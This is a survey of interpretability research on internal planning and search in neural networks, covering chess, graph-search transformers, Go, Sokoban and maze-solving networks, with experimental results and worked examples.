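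The last layer adds about 600 points to the network's tournament rating, so its preferences must be right far more often than not. Its preference for caution makes sense in most positions, because most sacrifices lose. But the network seems to apply this preference even where its own lookahead has found a sacrifice that works, and it seems to have no reliable way to tell how far to trust each. The paper does not describe how the last layer implements the preference, and its causal tests cover only one network.

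The network has a second output, the value head, which shares all 15 layers with the policy and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it estimates a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This comparison requires running the network again on each new position. On the puzzle position itself, the value head doesn't detect the win.

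| Average chance of winning, according to the value head | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| before the first move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| after the correct first move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The value head's 21.6% is close to the average value of the positions that could follow, weighted by the probability the policy gives to the move leading to each, which is 23.0% for forgotten puzzles. The value head thus estimates how the game will go if the policy chooses the moves, and the policy gives the solution only 16.9% on average. A player who had compared the lines and found the win would instead rate the position by its best move. Whatever the middle layers compute about the winning line, it doesn't change either output enough to reflect the win.

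One step of explicit lookahead would correct most of these errors, since it would let the value head score the position after the move. The full engine's tree search does this. When Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek took the engine's move probabilities from layer 13 instead of the last layer, it recovered forgotten puzzles with less search, because the solution started with a higher prior. On puzzles that the network already solves, the search was more efficient with the last layer's probabilities. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, layer 13's probabilities are also closer than the final output to the visit counts that training would have used as the target.

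None of the three studies has found an evaluator inside the pass that scores the position at the end of an imagined line as the value head scores the board it receives. L12H12 carries information from the third move's square to the first's, but that information could be a judgment of the resulting position or just the fact that a strong move exists there. The studies also haven't found a loop, in which the network repeats one step of lookahead in layer after layer. Some of Cruz's results suggest there isn't one, because in certain five-move puzzles L12H12 passes information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's, whereas a loop would be expected to pass it through the third's. To identify an evaluator, researchers would need to find a part of the network where patching changes the network's assessment of a line while probes still decode the same moves in that line.

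## How transformers build search out of local steps

Researchers have found no repeated lookahead step in Leela's network, but they cannot tell in advance which steps a chess position requires. Route-finding problems are easier to study because researchers know every step between the question and the answer. Some small transformers trained on these problems have learned a step that successive layers repeat, each starting from the previous layer's result.

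### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights. Each problem is a tree of 16 numbered nodes that branches out from a root, and each node leads to at most two others. The input lists the tree's 15 edges as pairs of connected nodes, followed by the goal, which is always a leaf (a node that leads nowhere), and then the root. The network writes the path from root to goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The researchers calculate that there are about $2 \times 10^{20}$ such trees, so the network can't have memorized them.

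In one of their examples the root is node 9 and the goal is node 11. Two branches leave the root:

- 9, 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12, 10, 11
- 9, 7, 8, 14, 4, 3, 2

The only decision is the first one, between 1 and 7. A network going forward from the root would have to follow both branches, but going backward from the goal involves no choice because every node has only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same task, also explains that finding the path from root to goal means first finding the path from goal to root and then reversing it.

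In the first layer, the attention head copies each edge's starting node to the position of its end node. A probe can then read the whole edge from that position with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before the layer. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The same layer copies the goal to the final position, where the network predicts the next node.

Each later layer can take one step up the tree. Its head finds the edge that ends in the node reached so far and copies the node where that edge starts. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a deduction head. In the example, layer 2 finds the edge from 10 to 11 and writes 10. Layers 3 to 6 then write 12, 6, 0 and 15 in turn. A network with *L* layers can climb *L* − 1 edges this way, so the six-layer network here can climb five.

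The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another input that should carry the same information. If layer 4 contributes only the node three steps above the goal, then swapping in its output from any other tree with the same node in that position should not hurt performance. The network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges when the researchers made such swaps in each layer. A sharper test would be to change the activation to encode a different node and see whether the later layers climb the tree from there.

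### Partial chains and a fallback rule

The goal in the example is nine edges from the root, so a chain of five steps ends at node 15 and does not reach the decision between 1 and 7. For longer paths, the network builds other chains at the same time, at positions that hold nothing useful, such as commas, or whose content it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Each one picks up a node in the first layer and climbs from there using the same deduction heads.

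The starting node depends mainly on the token's position. Position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. Because each position in this transformer can draw only on earlier text, and the goal comes after the edges, the network builds these chains before it has any information about which will be useful.

The table shows how two register tokens could solve the example. The starting nodes are chosen for illustration.

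| Layer | Final position | Register token A | Register token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | adds 0, 15, 13 from A | | |
| 6 | adds 5, 1, 9 from B | | |

After layer 4, the chain at the final position ends at node 6, where A's chain begins, and A's chain ends at node 13, where B's begins. Joining the three chains connects the goal to the root through node 1, so the network outputs 1.

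A probe could read the partial chains from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. Overwriting these tokens with activations from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four edges and little effect on paths of five. It did substantial damage on longer paths, but the overwritten tokens did not fully determine the answer, which suggests that something else contributes.

Part of the rest comes from a simple rule in the last two layers. Every edge, except those that start at the current node, lowers the score of the node where it ends and raises that of the node where it starts. Nodes already on the path also lose points. If each effect counts for one point, nodes 1 and 7 both score +1 in the example, the leaves 11 and 2 score −1, and the root loses a point for being on the path. All other nodes score 0. The rule thus identifies the two possible next nodes but doesn't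 distinguish between them. If node 7 were a leaf, it would score 0, and the network would correctly choose node 1.

The rule looks one step ahead and uses a crude evaluator that only distinguishes leaves from other nodes. It helps most on long paths, because a long path uses most of the 16 nodes and leaves only short side branches. The network therefore combines a heuristic with exact chaining over short distances, though the chaining is cleaner than one would expect from Hobbhahn and Peigné's predictions. Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, and they caution that language models may not work this way.

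### Merging sets of reachable nodes

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) reports networks that search faster than by climbing one edge per layer. Each network receives a graph that has no loops but can have several routes to the same node, and it has to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. At each node's position, the network stores a set of nodes that can be reached from that node. In each layer, it finds a node at the outer limit of this set and adds the set stored for that node.

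If node 9 in the example above has a set covering the next four steps, that set extends to node 15. Node 15's set covers the four steps after that, to node 10, so merging the two doubles node 9's reach to eight steps. Another merge adds the goal. The network merges sets for all nodes in parallel. Starting from single edges, the reach grows from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, so four merges cover a distance that would take nine backward steps. The network can then choose between nodes 1 and 7 by checking which one's set contains 11. This is search in the full sense, because the network compares candidates by where they lead.

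Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can check, before each move, whether the goal lies within $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps. In their construction, the first two layers set up the initial sets, each middle layer doubles the reach, and the last layer picks the move.

| Layers | Reach when climbing one edge per layer | Reach in Ma and Sojoudi's construction |
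|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 129 |
| 15 | 14 | 4,097 |

A chess network with 15 layers can't use this construction to look 4,097 moves ahead. The construction needs the whole graph in its input, and its vectors must grow with the number of nodes because each vector stores a set of nodes. A chess network's input doesn't include the positions that could follow the current one, and within a few moves there are too many of them to store. Ma and Sojoudi also prove only that suitable weights exist, and they think large trained models search approximately, using heuristics.

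Saparov and colleagues tested whether their trained networks merge sets by disturbing one attention connection at a time on 2,000 problems. They traced what information each important connection relied on and looked for an unbroken sequence of merges along the path to the goal. They found one for almost all problems in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one. However, many of the merges did not use the largest sets available. The researchers explain that the networks had more layers than they needed, so training did not require them to double their reach with each merge.

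### Learning to search

Whether a network learns to merge sets depends on its training problems. Saparov and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, the number of steps needed to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. The lookahead is usually one or two in randomly generated graphs. A six-layer network trained on 883 million such problems did poorly at a lookahead of five, although some of its training problems had been that hard. The researchers then built a balanced set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and shortcuts didn't help. A network with the same architecture learned this set almost perfectly.

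A network trained on a balanced set with lookaheads of at most 12 could also solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no higher. The architecture can handle 20, so the limit came from training. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) point out that the mixture of easy and hard problems also matters, since small transformers trained on a single lookahead at a time got no further than three steps.

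Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of different sizes, with 14 random starting points per size and 236 million problems per run. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that reached 99.5% training accuracy fell almost to zero. For graphs of up to 31 nodes, they also varied network size. Larger networks found a partial solution sooner but did not need less training to find the full one.

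Writing out intermediate steps didn't remove the problem. Saparov and colleagues trained networks to explore a graph one node at a time and go back when they reached a dead end. A three-layer network could learn this at every graph size tested, but it still had more trouble with larger graphs, and making the network bigger didn't help. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger ones, or training that gradually increases in difficulty, might do better.

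### How a Go network reads ladders

In Go, two players place stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid, and a group of stones with no empty point next to it is captured. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with only one empty neighboring point. The defender extends the group, the attacker closes in again, and this repeats diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies on this route, the group connects to it and escapes. A person can read a ladder by mentally repeating the same small step, so ladders are a natural place to look for a repeated computation in a network.

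*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studies the network of Leela Zero, an open Go program modeled on AlphaGo Zero (not to be confused with Leela Chess Zero), without its external search. The network has 40 layers of two convolutions each, and each convolution updates every point from the points around it. Information can therefore travel at most two points per layer and needs at least nine layers to cross the board. Attention has no such limit, which is why the sets above can double their reach.

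Du built 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. On average, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one. Each layer stores 256 numbers, called channels, for each point on the board. Du copied channel 118 alone, and only in the first five layers, from the boards with a breaker into the boards without one. This produced 79.9% of the change in log probability that an actual breaker causes. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. In one example, the breaker was so far from the ladder that its influence needed at least four layers to arrive, and channel 118 clearly differed between the two boards by layer 4, about as early as possible.

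Another of Du's tests is evidence against this being a step-by-step simulation of the ladder. When Du moved a black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 barely changed. The channel therefore seems to indicate that a stone lies somewhere along a diagonal, whether or not a ladder is running toward it. Du traced the channel back to 154 combinations of layer and channel, but these accounted for only about 40% of its effect, so how it forms is still largely unknown.

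### Arithmetic by adding up rules

The standard school method of arithmetic works through the columns in order, since each column needs the carry from the one before. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, use a different method. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network increase the score of the right answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for this.

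Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules that people can recognize, such as the first number being even. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third does the same for numbers between 140 and 165. Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all three.

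They then switched off all neurons that follow a given rule. Accuracy on problems the rule applies to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The remaining rules were often enough to produce the right answer. The rules also explain some of the models' errors. Problems the model got wrong had more neurons whose rules applied, on average, than problems it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The researchers also tracked the rules through training in another model, Pythia, and found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

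These models represent every number up to a limit (1,000 in Llama 3) as a single token, so they can't easily apply a method that works on individual digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that split numbers into digits might have learned a different method.

### When a set of rules works as a search

A deduction head is as simple as one of these neurons, since it only looks up one edge. It can take part in a search because later layers build on its result. Layer 4 can't find node 6 until layer 3 has supplied node 12, so the steps have to happen in order. Arithmetic neurons mostly add support for an answer to a running total, which is the same whichever layer adds it. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and prepare information for later layers, so order can still matter. This difference is testable, because breaking one link in a chain should disrupt every later step, while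 removing one rule from a sum should only weaken the total, as in the 29-point drop.

A step in a search also has to work on many inputs. A deduction head climbs from any node in any tree, but a rule that applies only to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with 40 + 30. Finally, a method that repeats a general step should be able to handle larger problems than those in training, at least until the model runs out of layers.

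| Mechanism | Do later steps need earlier results? | Does the same step serve different inputs? | Does it work beyond the training range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction heads | yes | yes, for any node | unknown, since all test trees had 16 nodes |
| Merging of sets | yes | yes, for any node | up to 14 steps after training on 12 |
| Ladder channels in Leela Zero | information has to spread layer by layer | similar but separate channels for different directions | worse on ladders of unusual starting length |
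| Arithmetic neurons | mostly not | no, each covers its own pattern | unknown above 1,000, and imperfect below it |

Only the two route-finding mechanisms clearly meet the first two conditions, and nothing in the table does well on the third. Even a chain that meets all three may not determine what the network does. For example, Leela's chess network solves some puzzles in its middle layers but then gets them wrong in its final output.

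A general step can also fail on a new kind of input because of its own logic. In Go, a group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Researchers have beaten KataGo, a stronger Go program than Leela Zero, by capturing very large groups that form a ring. A Go player who commented on Du's post suspects that these networks count eyes by passing partial counts from one part of a group to the next. This would normally give the right total, but in a ring a partial count could travel all the way around and be added twice, so the network would rate a doomed group as safe. If that is right, the network does the steps in the right order and uses the same step for every group, but the method fails on rings because training games rarely contain them. Merging sets would avoid this error, because adding a node to a set that already contains it changes nothing.

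## How a recurrent network plans in Sokoban

A recurrent network can continue its lookahead from one move to the next, while Leela's network and the small transformers that search graphs have to finish any lookahead within a single forward pass. Researchers have analyzed one recurrent network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, in enough detail to describe how its plans start, grow and displace one another.

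### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes and walls around the edge. The unfiltered levels come from a random generator. The medium levels are ones that a small trained network failed to solve in ten attempts, and they used a stronger network to select the hard levels.

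Later studies examined a network called DRC(3,3). It stacks three convolutional layers like those in the Go network, except that each has a memory that stores 32 numbers, or channels, for every square of the grid. The network runs the stack three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. This gives it nine layers' worth of sequential computation per move, and its memory carries over to the next move. It outputs a policy and an estimate of future reward.

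The design contains no game rules, simulator or search procedure. Training was model-free, meaning it adjusted the weights according to the rewards the network collected and never required the network to predict where a move leads. The network gets 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target, and it also loses a little with each step. Guez and colleagues report a step penalty of 0.01, while the later studies use 0.1.

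### Signs of planning in the network's play

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior, expecting a planner to handle unfamiliar situations, learn from little data and make use of extra time. After a billion training steps, their recurrent network, DRC(3,3), solved 99% of new unfiltered levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and a network with a built-in module for simulating future moves solved 84%. When they raised the number of boxes from four to seven, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% in performance, compared with a published loss of 34% for the network with the simulation module.

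To test whether extra thinking time helps, the researchers made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It received the same picture at each step, so it could compute for longer but got no new information. This improved performance on medium levels by about 5%. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the network again and measured the gain from six such steps.

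| Levels | Solved without thinking steps | Solved with six thinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| medium | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| hard | 42.8% | 49.7% |

The 4.7-point gain on medium levels comes largely from avoiding early mistakes. When the network failed a level that it could solve with extra thinking time, it placed its first box about four steps too soon, which could block the rest of the solution. Performance dropped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps. These results suggest that the network improves something from tick to tick, but heuristics that need time to settle could produce the same gain.

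### Reading the plan from the memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that a planner in Sokoban would store its plan square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen.

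Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. These probes did far better than a probe that read the picture of the level, and letting them also read the surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first planned a short route that a wall blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. Five thinking steps give the network 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over these ticks.

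Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction pointing along the long route to its first square. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, both with these edits and with edits that used random directions of similar size.

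| Layer edited | Player's route, probe | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network uses this information, because changing it changes the route. However, the researchers built these levels by hand, and in some cases the random edits succeeded surprisingly often, with large differences between random directions.

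Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on the hard levels. Their probe for box pushes predicted at least 90% of the pushes 50 steps before they happened. To test causation, they edited the memory at one square to make the network push a box in another direction, which worked in 49.3% of cases. The edit often failed when the push would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked without trapping the box. For the player's own steps it was only 20.7%, so the network seems to plan mainly in terms of where boxes go.

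A network without recurrence can also store such a plan. A probe could read future box pushes from one with an F1 score of 84.5%, and the plan improved over the network's early and middle layers. But this network recomputes its plan from the picture at every move, so it can't refine the plan over several moves.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The trained network sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, which leaves the puzzle unchanged. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and training discounts later rewards by 3% per step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network paces because the extra ticks improve its plan enough to outweigh these losses.

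The network made 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same step of other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 otherwise. The distributions overlap, so some cycles are probably accidental.

Interventions support the explanation. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed its original path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. They also trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the networks stood still instead of pacing, while the total time spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly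 constant.

The network probably doesn't represent the fact that it is pacing. A probe for this reached an F1 score of 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. Training may have produced a tendency to circle while the plan is incomplete, without a mechanism for deciding to take more time.

### Channels that hold a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that individual channels encode the information that the probes extract. For example, if a box-down channel is active at a square, the network plans to push a box down from there.

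| Channel group | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| box movement | 20 | direction of a future push from each square |
| player movement | 10 | direction of a future step from each square |
| combined path | 29 | several directions at once |
| next action | 8 | the move about to happen |
| objects | 8 | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| unlabeled | 21 | no clear pattern |

The first three groups are the path channels, 59 in total. Some hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others, the long-term channels, hold moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network keep two plans for one square. If one box has to cross the square moving right and another has to cross it later moving down, a long-term channel holds the later push until the first box has passed.

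To test the labels, the researchers erased each channel's stored value, so the network lost only what it could not recompute from the current picture and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

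In a test on 10,000 moves, the researchers then edited channels to change the move the network was about to make. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the player channels. The test included pushes, although the player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Editing the next-action channels worked about 99% of the time, but this reveals little about planning because those channels directly determine the output.

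Hand-assigned labels have limits. A regression on the positions of objects and the network's later moves predicted channel activity with an average correlation of 66% for box channels and 48% for combined channels. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because the regression can't capture plans that the network represented and later discarded.

### How a path grows

The network updates each square by multiplying the values around it by a small grid of weights, called a kernel. Many kernels that connect path channels have a simple pattern, and Taufeeque and colleagues use that pattern to explain how a plan forms.

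1. Start: kernels that read the picture activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the player. Some of these pieces lead away from a box and others lead toward a target.
2. Extension: a forward kernel copies activity one square further in the direction of the push. If the network plans to push a box right from one square, the next square to the right also becomes active in the box-right channel. A backward kernel does the opposite and extends a path from the target toward the box. Turn kernels pass activity to the channel for another direction, but they are weaker, so paths go straight where they can.
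3. Stopping: channels and kernels that detect boxes, targets and walls add negative values there, which keep the path from running past its end.
4. Pruning: the extension kernels also carry negative values. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value spreads back along it and weakens it.
5. Selection: where two directions compete for the same square, each one's channel lowers the other's, and the stronger one wins. This happens only among short-term channels, so plans for later survive.
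6. Action: other kernels copy the box's path to the player channels, shifted by one square, because the player has to stand behind the box she pushes. The player channels also extend a path from the player to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the step planned for the player's current square.

Each application of a kernel extends a path by only one square, but the network has several channels per direction in different layers. These pass the path along within the same tick, so it can grow by more than one square per tick. On a level of 20 × 20 squares, the paths reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. After each move, the new picture erases the part of the plan that the network has just carried out.

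### Two equally good paths

The researchers traced one level in which two routes of equal length connect a box to a target. As a small example, suppose the box is in row 1, column 1, the target is in row 4, column 4, and walls fill the squares in between. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down.

| Route | Box-down active in (row, column) | Box-right active in (row, column) |
|---|---|---|
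| down, then right | (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) | (4,1), (4,2), (4,3) |
| right, then down | (1,4), (2,4), (3,4) | (1,1), (1,2), (1,3) |

The two routes conflict only at the box's square, (1,1), where both channels are active. In the level the researchers traced, parts of both routes were visible by the second tick, and the two directions were about equally strong at the box. The kernels kept extending both routes until about the eighth tick. At the sixth tick, just before the network's second move, the down channel became the stronger one at the box's square, and the other route faded.

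The weights explain why a tie doesn't last. At the end of training, the average weight that connects a direction's channels to themselves is about 0.5, and the average weight that connects them to another direction's channels is about −0.2. Ignoring the network's other inputs, the activities at the box's square change to

$$a'_{\text{down}} = 0.5\,a_{\text{down}} - 0.2\,a_{\text{right}}, \qquad a'_{\text{right}} = 0.5\,a_{\text{right}} - 0.2\,a_{\text{down}}.$$

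If the down channel starts at 1 and the right channel at 0.95, their ratio is 1.05. The ratio grows to 1.13, 1.32, 1.97 and 7.3 over the next four rounds, and the right channel turns negative in the fifth. In the real network, the down channel also reinforces itself more strongly than the right channel does, which breaks exact ties.

To confirm this, the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, and both routes then stayed active. They found the same kind of channels and extension kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting weights, and most of these networks also showed the mutual suppression. In the main network, the suppression pattern appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

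### Dead ends and larger levels

In a larger level, a path growing backward from the target reached a square where it could continue straight or turn. The straight route was stronger at first, but it led to a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall, weakened the straight route at the junction, and let the turning route grow until it met the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a path straight through the wall.

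They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which the activity at a planned square had dropped by more than half next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Some of the short-term drops probably come from competition between paths instead of dead ends.

On much larger levels, the paths fade before they connect. The network's output layers accept only 10 × 10 grids, so in the 2024 study Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a small probe that reads the next move. The network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions. It also solved zigzag corridors up to 15 × 15 squares but no larger ones, however much thinking time it had.

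Multiplying by 1.2 two sets of weights that update the memory kept the paths active for longer. The network then solved zigzags up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the dead end. The main text of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix shows that at 1.4 the plan on the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and couldn't backtrack. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling both full sets of weights. The experiment supports the idea that fading paths limit the network, but it doesn't isolate the extension kernels as the cause.

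### What the mechanism shares with a search program

A search program usually needs a transition model, which computes the state that results from an action. The extension kernels do part of this computation. They encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative values at walls rule out impossible pushes. But only parts of a transition model have been identified, and a path channel marks planned pushes without storing a complete board for each future step.

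The path channels also partly resemble an action-value function, which estimates the reward that follows each action. Targets add positive activity and obstacles add negative activity, both spread along the paths, and the network chooses the direction with the strongest activity. However, these values leave out the penalty for each step. If they included it, long paths would have weaker activity than short ones.

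Taufeeque and colleagues tested how the network chooses between paths on a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7. They set the network's memory so that each path had two squares left to fill in. The network took the longer path, although its six extra pushes reduced the reward by 0.6. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network took the shorter one. It seems to prefer the path that connects first and most strongly. Each kernel extends a path by one square, so short paths normally connect first, and in ordinary play the network appears to prefer them for being short. This evidence comes from a single level with an artificial starting memory, but it fits the way the kernels work.

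The network's separate estimate of future reward does seem to reflect path length. Probes could read this estimate almost perfectly from the memory as a whole, probably by counting the squares on the planned path. But the 2024 study didn't find a separate value for each plan, so the network may have information about its plan's length and still choose between paths without using it.

The pruning of dead ends resembles backtracking, in which a program returns to an earlier choice and tries another option. A textbook program keeps a list of the options it hasn't tried, while in the network a suppressed path grows back when the path that suppressed it weakens. The network's choice of plan also depends on factors unrelated to the plan's quality, such as its preference for going straight and its bias toward pushing down. Moving the player by one square can change which plan it chooses. Nobody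 has yet explained how the network switches between boxes.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search, because they found no sign that it evaluated competing plans and no strong link between its thinking time and the work an A* search needs. The two-path level suggests that it does search. The network holds two candidate paths at the same time, ranks them by their activity, and selects one. This is a small search in which the evaluator measures how well a path has connected but ignores its length.

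The 2025 paper also presents the network as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. It identifies the planning process as the internal optimizer and the path channels as its learned value function, which differs from the training reward because it omits the step cost. An earlier post on the replication, *Pacing Outside the Box*, had called Guez and colleagues' network a mesa-optimizer and released it for research on differences between learned objectives and training rewards. Whether the label fits depends on whether the network pursues its goal as a full search would.

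## Repeated local updates in mazes, Sudoku and other puzzles

The Sokoban network extends a planned path one square at a time and updates each square using only nearby values. A local rule like this can solve a global problem if it runs enough times, whether or not it considers alternatives. For example, two simple rules can solve mazes, but only one of them compares routes.

### Two rules for one maze

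In this maze, S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall and a dot is an open square. A walker can move up, down, left or right.

```
S . . # .
# # . # .
. . . . .
. # # # #
. . . . G
```

Dead-end filling turns every open square with a single open neighbor into a wall, except S and G, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the first round, only the top right corner qualifies. The square below it then has one open neighbor left and becomes a wall in the second round. After four rounds the side corridor is filled, and the 13 squares still open form the path from S to G. No square ever holds information about where G lies or how long the path is.

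Value iteration gives each square a number, at first 0, and repeatedly applies

$$V(s) = \max_{s'}\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,],$$

where *s′* runs over the open neighbors of *s*. Let the reward *r* be 1 for a step onto G and 0 for any other step, and let γ be 0.9. G itself stays at 0, because the walk ends there. The first round gives the square next to G the value 1, the second gives the square before it 0.9, and S gets its value of 0.31 in round 12. On the map, the square to the left of the center then has the value 0.53 and the square to the right has 0.43, so a walker at the center goes left.

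Opening the wall just below the center creates a shortcut and a loop. Dead-end filling removes the side corridor but leaves both routes, because every square on the loop has at least two open neighbors. Value iteration gives 0.81 to the new opening and 0.66 to the square on the left, so the walker takes the shortcut. Dead-end filling can find the shortest route only if there is just one route.

Value iteration needs one round per step, so the number of rounds grows with the length of the corridors. In mazes of this type, where junctions lie on every second square, a single corridor can wind through an entire *n* × *n* grid and be $(n^2 + 2n - 3)/2$ steps long.

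| Maze | Rounds for the longest possible path |
|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 48 |
| 13 × 13 | 96 |
| 59 × 59 | 1,798 |
| 201 × 201 | 20,400 |

Most mazes need far fewer, but a large one can still take more rounds than a network has layers, unless the network is recurrent.

### Networks that run longer on larger mazes

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, tested whether a network can learn to solve mazes by repeating a local update. Their network repeatedly applies the same block of four convolutional layers to its own activations, then marks the squares on the path. They trained it on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 squares and tested it on mazes of 13 × 13. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 iterations and over 70% when run for 25.

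In one example, the output after four iterations showed two routes leaving the start, and by the seventh only the correct one remained. This sequence is consistent with the network comparing two candidate routes, but dead-end filling would also produce it, by shrinking the wrong route from its far end without comparing it to the right one.

These first networks also deteriorated if they ran for much longer than in training. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem overthinking and makes two changes to address it. The network receives the picture of the maze at every iteration, so it always has access to the problem. For part of the training, the network also runs for a random number of iterations and then learns to finish from the state it has reached, which discourages behavior tied to a particular iteration.

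The new networks still trained on 9 × 9 mazes, with at most 30 iterations. They solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes on average, or 83% without the change to the training, while earlier networks solved none or almost none. The new networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes with 201 × 201 squares, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. Solving one 801 × 801 maze took 20,000 iterations.

Bansal and colleagues also set the network's activations to zero after it had solved a maze, and it solved the maze again. When they swapped in activations from a different maze, it returned to the solution of the maze in its input. The solution thus behaves like a fixed point, a state that the rule no longer changes, and applying the rule repeatedly leads to it from many starting states.

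### Where the mazes change in other ways

Test mazes can differ from training mazes in ways other than size. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the network from Bansal and colleagues, which they call DT-Net, and a second one, PI-Net, designed to settle at a fixed point, in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at each size tested, up to 99 × 99.

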